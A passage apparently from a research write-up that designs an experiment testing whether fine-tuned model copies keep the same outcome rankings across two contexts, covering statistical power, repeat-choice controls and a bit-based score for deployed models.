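Sixty copies are enough to detect a moderate effect. Shuffled copies should make the same choice in both contexts about half the time. If the real copies do so 65 per cent of the time, a test with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would detect the difference nearly nine times in ten. The experimenter must also confirm that the copies learned their rankings in training. If they did not, a result near zero would show only that the training had failed.

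Having the copies make each choice twice, in separate sessions, would bring the study to 720 choices and distinguish randomness from disagreement between contexts. If copies repeat their own choices 82 per cent of the time within a context, we can't expect agreement between contexts to be much higher. If they repeat 95 per cent of their choices within each context but agree on only 60 per cent between contexts, the context is changing their preferences.

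We can also use the same six choices to score a deployed model without fine-tuning it. If we treat all six rankings as equally likely and expect one mistake in ten, a model that follows one ranking in both contexts gets a pointwise score of 2.5 bits. This is weak evidence, because a model that picked a new ranking at random for the second context would match the first ranking one time in six. Using ten sets of three unrelated outcomes would raise the score to about 25 bits and take only 60 choices.
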